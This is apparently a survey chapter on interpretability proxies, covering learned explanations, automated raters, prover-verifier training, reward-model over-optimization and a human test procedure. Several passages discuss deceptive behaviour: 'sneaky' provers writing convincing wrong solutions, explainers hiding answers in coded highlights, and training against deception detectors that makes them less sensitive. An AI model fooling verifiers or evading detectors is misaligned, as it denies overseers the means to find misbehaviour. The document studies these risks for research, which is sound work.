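| Images | 9,000 | 85.2% | 85.9% | 86.0% |
| Translation quality | 2,100 | 0.746 | 0.812 | 0.816 |
| Translation quality | 8,400 | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.856 |

On film reviews, the student learned as much from 500 examples with learned explanations as from 2,000 with explanations from the best fixed method. On the other tasks, the gain over the best fixed method was small or absent. Part of the gain may come from extra information, because the explainer also learns from the teacher's predictions on examples outside the student's training set.

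The student never sees an explanation when it is tested, so the explainer can't help it by hiding the answers in the explanations as a code. In earlier work that gave the student the explanation along with the input, explainers sometimes learned to do this. They might highlight punctuation for one answer and common words such as "the" for another, so that the student could read off the answer. Such explanations score extremely well, but a person learns nothing from them.

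Fernandes and colleagues also compared the explanations with human ones. In one set of film reviews, people had marked the words that justified each rating. The learned explanations ranked a marked word above an unmarked one 73% of the time, compared with 68% for the best fixed method and 75% for the best attention head. Identifying that head requires human labels. For images, three volunteers ranked four kinds of explanation by how closely each matched the way they would explain a similar decision, and the learned explanations ranked first.

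These checks show that the explanations look like human ones, but the method optimizes a different property. Nobody tested whether reading the explanations helps people predict the teacher. The student also has an advantage over a human reader, because gradient descent can adjust its attention directly to match the explanation, while a person who sees a highlighted word still has to guess why it matters.

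### Replacing the person who looks at pictures

For image models, researchers had already collected enough human answers to properly check a model meant to replace people. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports more than 130,000 answers about units in nine models, with 84 randomly chosen units for most of the models. People saw examples that activate a unit strongly and weakly, then picked which of two new pictures activates it more. A program later took the same test on ResNet-50.

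That is roughly 170 answers per unit, for a small sample of the units in each model. At 8 cents each, the answers would cost about $10,000, and the same work would be needed again after any further training. As the title indicates, larger models and datasets had not made units easier to understand. (Steerling-8B's developer found its own measures improving with scale, but those measured named concepts in a model built to have them.)

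Zimmermann and colleagues replace the person with a program that compares how similar pictures look. Suppose one new picture has an average similarity of 0.7 to the strongly activating examples and 0.4 to the weakly activating ones, while the other has 0.5 to both. The program would choose the first, much as a person would. The choice is easy when a unit responds only to dog faces, because its examples resemble each other. If it responds to dog faces, car wheels and some kinds of lettering, similarity is a poor guide, and people tend to struggle too.

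This stand-in needs only a general measure of visual similarity, so it can score units that nobody has looked at. A reward model, by contrast, has to learn what people think of each new network. The project page for *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the stand-in reproduces the ranking of models from the human study. The researchers also tested its predictions in a new experiment with people, which is stronger evidence than agreement with old answers, since that could come from luck or tuning.

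However, the score measures only the narrow skill of telling which picture activates a unit, and a person who can do that may not know what the unit contributes to the network's decision. The program also has to find each unit's most activating pictures. A small change in the network either reorders these pictures or leaves them as they were, so the score, like a count of weights, is flat except where the order changes.

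Language models can do a less rigid version of the task, since they can describe what a set of pictures has in common. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares three methods of generating pictures that show what a feature inside an image model responds to. Four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, looked at sets of four pictures for each of 100 features, without knowing which method had produced them. They described what each set had in common and rated how clear that shared idea was from 1 to 4. The people and both AI models gave the same method the highest scores.

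That agreement is encouraging, but the study used its AI raters to compare three finished methods, and choosing the best of three is much easier than giving every feature a useful score. To be useful for training, such ratings would need to stay accurate for small differences between pictures and for kinds of picture the raters had never seen.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Readers sometimes care more about whether an answer is right than how the model arrived at it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call an output legible if its reasoning is clear and easy to check. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family to write legible solutions to grade-school math problems, using a much smaller model in place of the human checker.

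In the first experiment, rewarding the large model only for correct final answers raised its accuracy but made its solutions longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate. When an objective ignores legibility, training can reduce it for a small gain in accuracy.

The large model is called the prover and the small one the verifier. The goal has two parts, which Kirchner and colleagues adapt from the theory of proofs:

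- **Completeness:** the prover writes correct solutions, and the verifier accepts them.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover of the same kind that is trying to fool it.

The prover has to play two roles for the sake of soundness. In the helpful role, it tries to write convincing solutions that are correct, and in the sneaky role, convincing solutions that are incorrect. The verifier trains on the sneaky solutions to get better at finding subtle mistakes, so that the helpful prover can't succeed just by sounding confident.

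#### One round of training

In each of several training rounds, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. It is trained with the same pairwise loss as a reward model, with the correct solution in place of the one people preferred. The problems have known answers, so a program can label the solutions instead of people.

Reinforcement learning then trains the prover against that verifier. The program collects several solutions to a problem, subtracts their average verifier score from each score, and computes the rewards from the differences. The table shows how the rewards depend on the role the prover had when it wrote each solution, using four invented solutions with an average score of 0.5.

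| Solution | Verifier's score | Minus the average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Incorrect | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the third row, a helpful prover gets −1 for a correct solution that the verifier rates as unconvincing, which is worse than the −0.5 it gets for a fairly convincing mistake. This contradicts the theory behind the method, which requires every correct solution from a helpful prover to earn more than every incorrect one.

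Kirchner and colleagues tried a reward that met the requirement, but training with it worked less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

After each round, the new solutions are added to the verifier's training data. Both models then restart from their original weights, so only this harder training data carries over.

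The method worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable, perhaps because the verifier was too weak to check anything. With equal compute, the verifier did not become harder to fool, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes. The researchers caution that the method might have worked in both cases with better settings.

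#### Whether people could check the solutions

The verifier's approval was only a proxy, so the researchers again gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these were as easy to check as the original model's, and the prover was substantially better at math. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

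The sneaky solutions became harder for both people and the verifier to catch. This suggests that similar things are difficult for the small model and the hurried people, although the finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. In another flawed pilot, the researchers rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, with no roles and no check on correctness, and found no significant change in how well people judged the solutions.

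This is some of the best evidence that training against a stand-in can help real people, because people benefited even though nobody trained the verifier on human judgments. But it covers only one set of easy problems with standard solutions. The method also depends on known answers, which are missing for many of the questions where people most need to check a model's reasoning. A good medical decision, for example, may have no proof that a program can grade.

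A legible solution may not explain how the model found the answer. The prover could find it in a way nobody understands, then write out a textbook derivation. Kirchner and colleagues accept this, and suggest using one model to find the answer and a second to write it up for people, which might avoid the loss of accuracy that comes from training for legibility. They also worry that training a model's reasoning directly could encourage it to hide its intentions. Separating the write-up from the reasoning does no harm if the reader only wants to check a sum, but it removes most of the information useful for predicting how the model will behave next time.

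### When the stand-ins disagree

A student model that learns from explanations and a judge model that reads them could each plausibly replace a person. If they measured the same thing, a developer could train against whichever took less computation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether they do, using six kinds of explanation from three language models with seven or eight billion parameters.

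The models answered questions about short Wikipedia passages. In the first test, the judge, GPT-5-mini, saw a question and a model's answer, then predicted the same model's answer to another question about the same passage. It did this for 1,204 pairs of questions, with and without the model's explanation of its first answer. In the second test, a smaller student model learned to imitate the model's answers. One version learned from the answers alone and another from both the answers and the explanations. Neither saw an explanation when it was tested.

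The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions, for two of the three models.

| Explanation | Llama, judge | Llama, student | Mistral, judge | Mistral, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | −1.0 | +9.9 | 0.0 |
| That sentence and its most influential word | +8.9 | −1.0 | +8.1 | +0.1 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.1 | 0.0 |
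| Influential evidence, reworded by a language model | +1.7 | −0.7 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| The model's justification after its answer | +3.2 | +0.5 | +2.8 | +4.3 |
| The model's reasoning before its answer | +24.0 | +15.3 | +18.4 | +3.3 |

Quoting the most influential sentence helped the judge a great deal but didn't help the student. Step-by-step reasoning helped both. For Mistral, though, the reasoning helped the judge far more than the model's later justification did, while the justification helped the student slightly more.

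Hong and Roth also computed the rank correlation between the two tests for each kind of explanation. It was strongest for step-by-step reasoning and weak or negative for explanations built from fixed templates (the first three in the table). Each correlation uses only six pairs of numbers, from three models and two closely related ways of scoring, so the table is more informative than the correlations.

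In their account, the disagreement arises because the judge can use an explanation immediately, while the student has to learn something from it that applies to new questions. There may also be a simpler reason. The judge's instructions, as printed, include the questions and the first answer but not the passage. A sentence quoted from the passage therefore gives the judge text it hasn't seen, which could help it answer the second question without revealing anything about the model. The student always has the passage, so the quotation gives it nothing new.

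Two further results fit this explanation. A randomly chosen sentence also improved the judge's predictions of Llama's answers by 4.5 points, though this was much less than the influential sentence did. One model's reasoning also helped the judge predict other models' answers almost as much as those of the model that wrote it. Qwen's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's answers by 22.8 points and of Qwen's own by 22.3. Much of what the judge learned was evidently about the passage rather than about a particular model.

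The judges also differed from each other. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini, the gain from the most influential sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9 for Llama, while the gain from step-by-step reasoning fell only from 24.0 to 17.9. The best explanations ranked similarly under both judges, but a training objective also uses the size of the differences between them.

The rewording result shows a risk of training on ratings of clarity. When a language model reworded the influential evidence as a fluent sentence, the evidence lost nearly all its value to the judge. A rater who liked smooth prose would probably have preferred the fluent version, so training on that rater's scores would produce explanations that are pleasant to read but almost useless for predicting the model.

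A developer therefore has to choose a stand-in whose task resembles what users will do. The judge is closer to a doctor who reads an explanation beside one prediction, and the student is closer to an engineer who studies many explanations and then works without them. Hong and Roth did not test how closely either resembles a person, because no one in their experiments read the explanations and tried to make the same predictions.

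## Checking that the property improved and not only its score

A better score shows that training met its objective, but the model may be no easier to understand. The score may never have measured the property that users care about, or it may have tracked the property in ordinary models but stopped doing so once training began to optimize the score. The score improves in both cases, so a developer has to test the finished model with people.

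### Testing people on six image models

A useful test needs a task that people can get wrong and a known score for guessing. Colin and colleagues designed two such tasks to compare six image models. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from labeled pictures. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on broad data and reuse for many purposes. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from pictures alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from pictures with text.

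Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers first applied a sparse autoencoder to each model. This small network describes the neurons' activity as a mixture of a few features out of several thousand, each of which ideally stands for one thing. They then used the same 559 pictures for every model and picked the three features that mattered most to the model's classification of each picture, so people judged features that the models relied on.

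For each feature, participants saw an artificial picture and nine photographs that strongly activate it, along with heatmaps showing where the feature was active in each photograph. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, and others described the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

A careless click is more likely to land on a feature that covers half the picture than on one that covers a corner, so the score has to allow for this. Let $p$ be the share of the picture that is less active than the clicked point, and let $p_\mu$ be the share that is less active than the picture's average. The score is

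$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose 70% of a picture is less active than average. A click on a point more active than 85% of the picture scores 0.75, and a click on one more active than 35% scores 0.25.

A point of average activity scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues incorrectly treat as the chance level. In this example, clicks scattered evenly over the picture would average 0.40, and they would average less if the feature were more sharply focused. The formula therefore slightly handicaps models with focused features.

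Two programs scored the descriptions. One measured plausibility, or how well each description matched the most active parts of the nine photographs. Descriptions of unrelated features score 0.19 on this scale. The other program measured agreement, or how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

| Model | Learned from | Clicks (0 to 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
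|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labeled pictures | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labeled pictures | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Pictures and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Pictures and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models of about the same size on clicks, plausibility and agreement. But the size of its lead in clicks depends on how the program draws the heatmaps. Rescoring the same clicks with a different kind of heatmap cut ViT-B's lead over the nearest foundation model from 6.3 points to 1.4, and ViT-S dropped below both CLIP and DINOv3. The differences in plausibility are small but more stable. The two models trained on labels stayed ahead with each of six other scoring programs.

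The foundation models classify pictures more accurately, so greater capability might make models less interpretable. Colin and colleagues reject this explanation because interpretability did not correlate significantly with performance on any benchmark. But the correlations were between −0.48 and −0.60 for classification accuracy, and between −0.54 and −0.77 for performance at outlining objects. Six models are too few to tell whether correlations of that size are due to chance or reflect a real trade-off.

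### Guessing without understanding

Earlier studies asked people which of two new pictures activates a unit more. Guessing should be right half the time, but people can sometimes use the weakly activating examples to rule out the wrong picture. If those examples show corn, the unit doesn't detect corn, so a new picture of corn is probably the wrong choice.

Colin and colleagues measured how much this helps by replacing the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% of the time for ViT-B/32, another image model. With 2,480 answers for the first model and 1,840 for the second, neither result is likely to be luck.

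| Model | Correct in the original study | Correct with uninformative pictures | Gain | Gain as a share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23.0 points | 57.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | 26.4 points | 56.9% |

The original study ranked ResNet-50 above ViT-B/32, but subtracting each model's guessing level from its score reverses the order. Colin and colleagues conclude that raw scores from this task cannot be compared across models. They are right, but the reversal depends on using subtraction. ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points above its guessing level, while ViT-B/32 could gain 46.4. If each gain is divided by the maximum possible gain, the two models are practically equal.

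Zimmermann and colleagues built a program to take this same test in place of people, so the program's score may partly reflect how easy the wrong picture is to eliminate. A developer who trained a network to raise that score could make the wrong pictures easier to rule out without making the units easier to understand.

Asking people how well they understand a model is no substitute for testing their understanding. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but they were worst at locating those features and agreed least about what they were. A developer who relied on that confidence would have chosen DINOv2. Across the six models, confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30).

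### Traits that might become objectives

Colin and colleagues also looked for measurable traits of the models that went with human understanding. The best was locality, the degree to which a feature is active in only a small part of a picture. They calculated it from the $n$ pixel values $x$ of each heatmap:

$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \left(\sum_i |x_i|\right) / \sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

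A four-pixel heatmap has $H = 0$ if all four pixels are equally active, $H = 0.59$ if two are equally active and the other two are inactive, and $H = 1$ if only one is active. Across the six models, locality had a correlation of 0.91 with click scores, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement.

A second trait was coarse agreement with human categories. People judge a buffalo and a spider to be more alike than either is to grass, and a model matches their judgment if its internal descriptions of the three show the same pattern. On one set of such judgments, this agreement correlated at about 0.85 with all three measures of understanding. On another set, the correlations were lower and not significant. Agreement about finer distinctions, such as how alike two butterflies are, did not predict understanding.

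Locality could be turned into a penalty term, because $H$ has a usable gradient almost everywhere, but nobody in this study trained the same model with and without such a penalty and then tested both on people. DINOv3's training already encourages local features, and its click score is 8.6 points higher than DINOv2's. However, the two models also differ in other ways, and CLIP does as well as DINOv3.

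The correlations are also less reliable than they look, because the researchers calculated 33 of them from six models, and one or two would probably look significant by luck alone. $H$ ignores where the active pixels are, so ten scattered pixels score the same as ten in a cluster. Gradient descent could therefore raise $H$ with scattered features that people might find very confusing.

An earlier test shows that a reasonable idea can fail. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) studied feature visualizations, which are pictures that a program makes by adjusting pixels until a unit responds strongly. Their theory suggested that simpler units should be easier to understand from these pictures. They tested two measures of simplicity on 84 units for which they had human scores.

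For the first measure, the program started from a photograph that activated the unit, adjusted it in 512 steps, and recorded how far the picture strayed from a straight path. This deviation had a correlation of 0.02 with the human scores, which is practically zero. The second measure was the angle by which the path turned from each step to the next. Over the first few steps, this angle had a correlation of −0.36 with the human scores, so people did somewhat better on units with straighter paths. Including the later steps weakened the relationship.

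Both measures follow from the same idea, and only human data could have shown a developer which to use. Even the better one leaves most of the variation between units unexplained. Geirhos and colleagues call the result very preliminary and suggest enforcing such properties during training, then measuring whether people benefit. The human scores also came from the task with two new pictures, so people may sometimes have answered correctly by ruling out the wrong picture.

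### Different tasks need different properties

A measure supported by people's answers may still be useful for only one task. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) compares two people dealing with the same loan model. A rejected applicant wants to know which few changes would make the most difference. A compliance officer wants to know whether the model used gender or race at all, so an explanation that leaves out a small effect could hide a breach of the law.

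The researchers studied explanations that give each input feature a weight. An explanation is faithful if its weights match what the model did, robust if it changes little when the input changes slightly, and sparse if it has few non-zero weights. A program optimized explanations for particular properties. Simulated users tried these explanations on three tasks, and real users then tested the predictions from the simulations.

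| Task | Property that helped |
|---|---|
| Check whether a decision used a forbidden feature | Faithfulness |
| Predict the model's decision | Faithfulness |
| Predict how the decision would change if the input changed | Robustness |

The last result makes sense, because an explanation of the original input helps answer a what-if question only if it still roughly applies after the input changes. The value of sparsity depended on how much effort users could spend reading the explanation. A sparsity penalty that helps users who are in a hurry could therefore remove details that users with more time would use.

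The simulations predicted these results before the human study, but they matched the best-performing participants most closely, so they may overestimate what an average user can do with an explanation. Nofshin and colleagues use them only to narrow the options for a human study, which seems right. They cite one survey that found more than 100 formulas for properties of explanations, including 23 for robustness. Another survey they cite found that only about a fifth of such work checks its measures on real users.

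Lage and colleagues' simulations had already shown that the best model by one proxy can rank badly by another. The results from human subjects also suggest that neither proxy is necessarily wrong, since each may suit a different task.

### Over-optimization

A proxy can pass all of these checks on ordinary models and still fail when training optimizes it. Suppose a program scores each model's readability out of 100, and a developer trains five networks with different penalty weights, then asks people to predict each network's outputs.

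| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Network's accuracy | Readability score | People's correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 40 | 61% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 55 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 89% | 68 | 76% |
| 1 | 89% | 79 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% | 88 | 64% |

Up to $\lambda = 0.1$, the score and people's predictions of the network improve together. After that, the score keeps rising while the predictions get worse. The last network scores more than twice as high as the untreated one, but people predict it only slightly better. A developer who saw only the first three columns would probably choose the last network.

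Training can raise a property's score without improving the property, which researchers call over-optimization. It is a case of Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured over-optimization in reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

Tracking human opinion throughout training would have required too many human judgments, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They treated its scores, which they called gold scores, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model, then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90% of those labels. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

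They optimized with reinforcement learning and with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the program keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. They measured how far optimization had gone by the KL divergence from the original model, which starts at zero and grows as the probabilities of the model's answers change. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

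With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gains and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimization reduces them. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, where the best of about 1,400 answers has a gold score of 1.25. The best of 60,000 answers would score 1.16, slightly less than the 1.18 for the best of 100.

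The researchers found the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the original data.

#### Why the gold score falls

Random errors in a proxy cannot by themselves explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for lucky noise, and the share of each gain that is real is

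$$\frac{\text{Var(true score)}}{\text{Var(true score)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

If the two variances are equal, a higher proxy score still means a higher true score on average, but the true score rises by only half as much.

Gao and colleagues suspect that the fall happens because optimization produces answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even after extra words stop helping. A penalty on tree size could fail in a similar way. Among ordinary networks, those with shorter paths may be easier to follow, but a very strong penalty produces networks unlike any for which this has been checked.

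Larger proxies and more data both delayed the fall in gold score or made it milder. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones did not. Penalizing the KL divergence, the usual precaution, had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. The researchers warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

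These experiments measure the gap between a small reward model and a large one, but not the gap between what a reward model predicts and what people want. Both models could make the same mistake, such as scoring confident prose too highly, and the gold score would not show it.

#### Later results

Over-optimization also occurs in some newer methods that adjust a language model directly from people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula used for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. The researchers tried to correct for answer length, a known weakness. This did not solve the problem and may have made it worse, so fixing one flaw evidently leaves others.

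Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far one can safely optimize with a given amount of human data. In a simplified model where the true scores are normally distributed, they prove that the gain cannot exceed

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of the true scores and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. With $\sigma = p = 1$ and 1,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 7.6 and the limit is 3.9. Moving the model further than $K = 7.6$ cannot raise this limit and risks over-optimization. A million comparisons raise the limit only to 5.4, so a thousand times as much data adds 38%.

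Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of $M$, as predicted. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxies, so the exact formula is less certain than the general pattern of steeply diminishing returns. They still need to test the prediction with human judgments and with full training, since they only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written.

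For interpretability, the shape of the curve matters more than the numbers in these formulas. No one has measured a similar curve relating average path length or circuit size to human understanding. Plumb and colleagues' user study found that people still benefited after training had optimized the ExpO score, but it compared only one penalized model with an ordinary one, so it cannot show whether a stronger penalty would have helped more or undone the benefit.

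### Training on what the tools read

Over-optimization causes a further problem when the score comes from a tool that people use to inspect models. For example, a developer might add to the loss the output of a program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) sets out the dispute over whether anyone should do this.

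Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2022 that training against a detector of unwanted thoughts partly removes those thoughts and partly makes them harder to detect. In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz called the practice "The Most Forbidden Technique". He argued that developers should train only on a model's outputs, because they need these detectors to find out when it misbehaves.

A toy calculation shows how this could happen without any intention on the model's part. Suppose the tool's reading is $r = cq$, where $q$ is the amount of the unwanted property and $c$ is the tool's sensitivity to it in this network. At $q = 1$ and $c = 0.8$, the reading is 0.8, and its slope is 0.8 with respect to $q$ and 1 with respect to $c$. If training can change both, one gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers $q$ to 0.92 and $c$ to 0.70. The reading drops by about 20%, but the property drops by only 8%,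 because the step also made the tool less sensitive.

Byrnes agrees with the objection for language models trained in the straightforward way, unless the tools are so thorough that they miss nothing, which he considers unlikely. He disagrees that the problem is unavoidable in every design.

Byrnes's counterexample is compassion. He claims that people have an innate reward that responds when they just believe a distant friend is suffering, so some part of the brain must read beliefs and pass the result to the reward system. On his account, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently, so the reward changes what a person wants but doesn't directly change the beliefs that produced it. In the toy calculation, this means training can change $q$ but not $c$.

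Byrnes qualified this himself in a note of 13 February 2026. Reward strengthens whatever behavior came before it, so if the system does something unwanted that the tool misses, training can make that behavior more common. The separation would stop training from directly creating such behavior but not from reinforcing it. Byrnes also notes that human social instincts are less reliable in practice than they seem in theory. He concludes only that the approach is not obviously doomed and deserves more study.

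The two sides therefore disagree less than the titles of their posts suggest. Both expect trouble when the training signal can alter the part of the network that the tool reads. Whether anyone can build a capable network that prevents this is still an open question. Byrnes considers the separation of beliefs and desires a major difference between brains and language models. One reader suggested applying updates from this signal only to the parameters responsible for desires, but acknowledged that such parameters may not exist. The post includes no experiments supporting either side.

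Another reader proposed avoiding the problem by having training change the model's written instructions instead of its weights. The instructions should stay clear because the model has to follow them, and people can read them after training to see what it has learned. This works only as long as people can understand the instructions as well as the model does.

The objection is weaker against some readability penalties. A weight is either zero or not, so training cannot make a count of non-zero weights less accurate. The usual risk remains that a model can have a low count and still be hard to read. The objection applies more directly to learned detectors, such as one that finds named concepts, because training can change the internal activity that the detector depends on. Either way, a developer needs some evidence that was not used in the loss.

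### A test procedure

The following procedure applies to any of the scores described so far.

1. **Hold out a human test.** Choose a task close to what users will do, such as predicting the model's next decision or finding a forbidden feature. Keep the answers out of the training objective, and do not use them to train a reward model. Include a control in which people do the task without the explanation, since they may guess well anyway, especially if the model nearly always gives the same answer.

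2. **Fix the test beforehand.** Write down the task, the number of people, the rules for excluding careless answers and the smallest improvement that would matter. Otherwise it is too easy to find some measure on which the new model looks better. If the test concerns the parts of a model, it is usually better to cover many parts than to ask many questions about a few. In a pilot by Colin and colleagues, estimates based on 30 of 80 neurons varied half as much as estimates based on all 80 with three answers each about a single picture. (The comparison flatters the first design a little, because 30 neurons are already a large share of the 80.)

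3. **Compare with an equally accurate untreated model.** Train it on the same data in the same way, but with $\lambda = 0$. If the penalty has reduced accuracy, an earlier version of the untreated model may be a fair match. Other differences in training can easily distort the comparison. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, gave small language models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using several training methods. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often, yet interpretability tools found it far more easily in some models than in others. A change in how readable a model seems may therefore come from the training method and not from the penalty.

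4. **Repeat the test as $\lambda$ rises.** Use new examples and, if possible, new people each time, so that practice does not look like improvement. In the invented table, 400 predictions per model would give each difference a standard error of about 3 points. That is enough to detect the fall from 76% to 64%, but not the fall from 76% to 73%. Detecting the smaller one at twice its standard error would take about 1,700 predictions per model, which would cost about $135 at 8 cents each.

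5. **Stop when the score and the test part.** If the score keeps improving while people's results level off or fall, go back to the last value of $\lambda$ at which both improved. In the table, that is 0.1. The best result in any series is probably a little lucky, so test that model once more on people who took no part in choosing it. If they do no better than with the untreated model, the proxy needs replacing, because a larger $\lambda$ would only push training further towards the wrong target.
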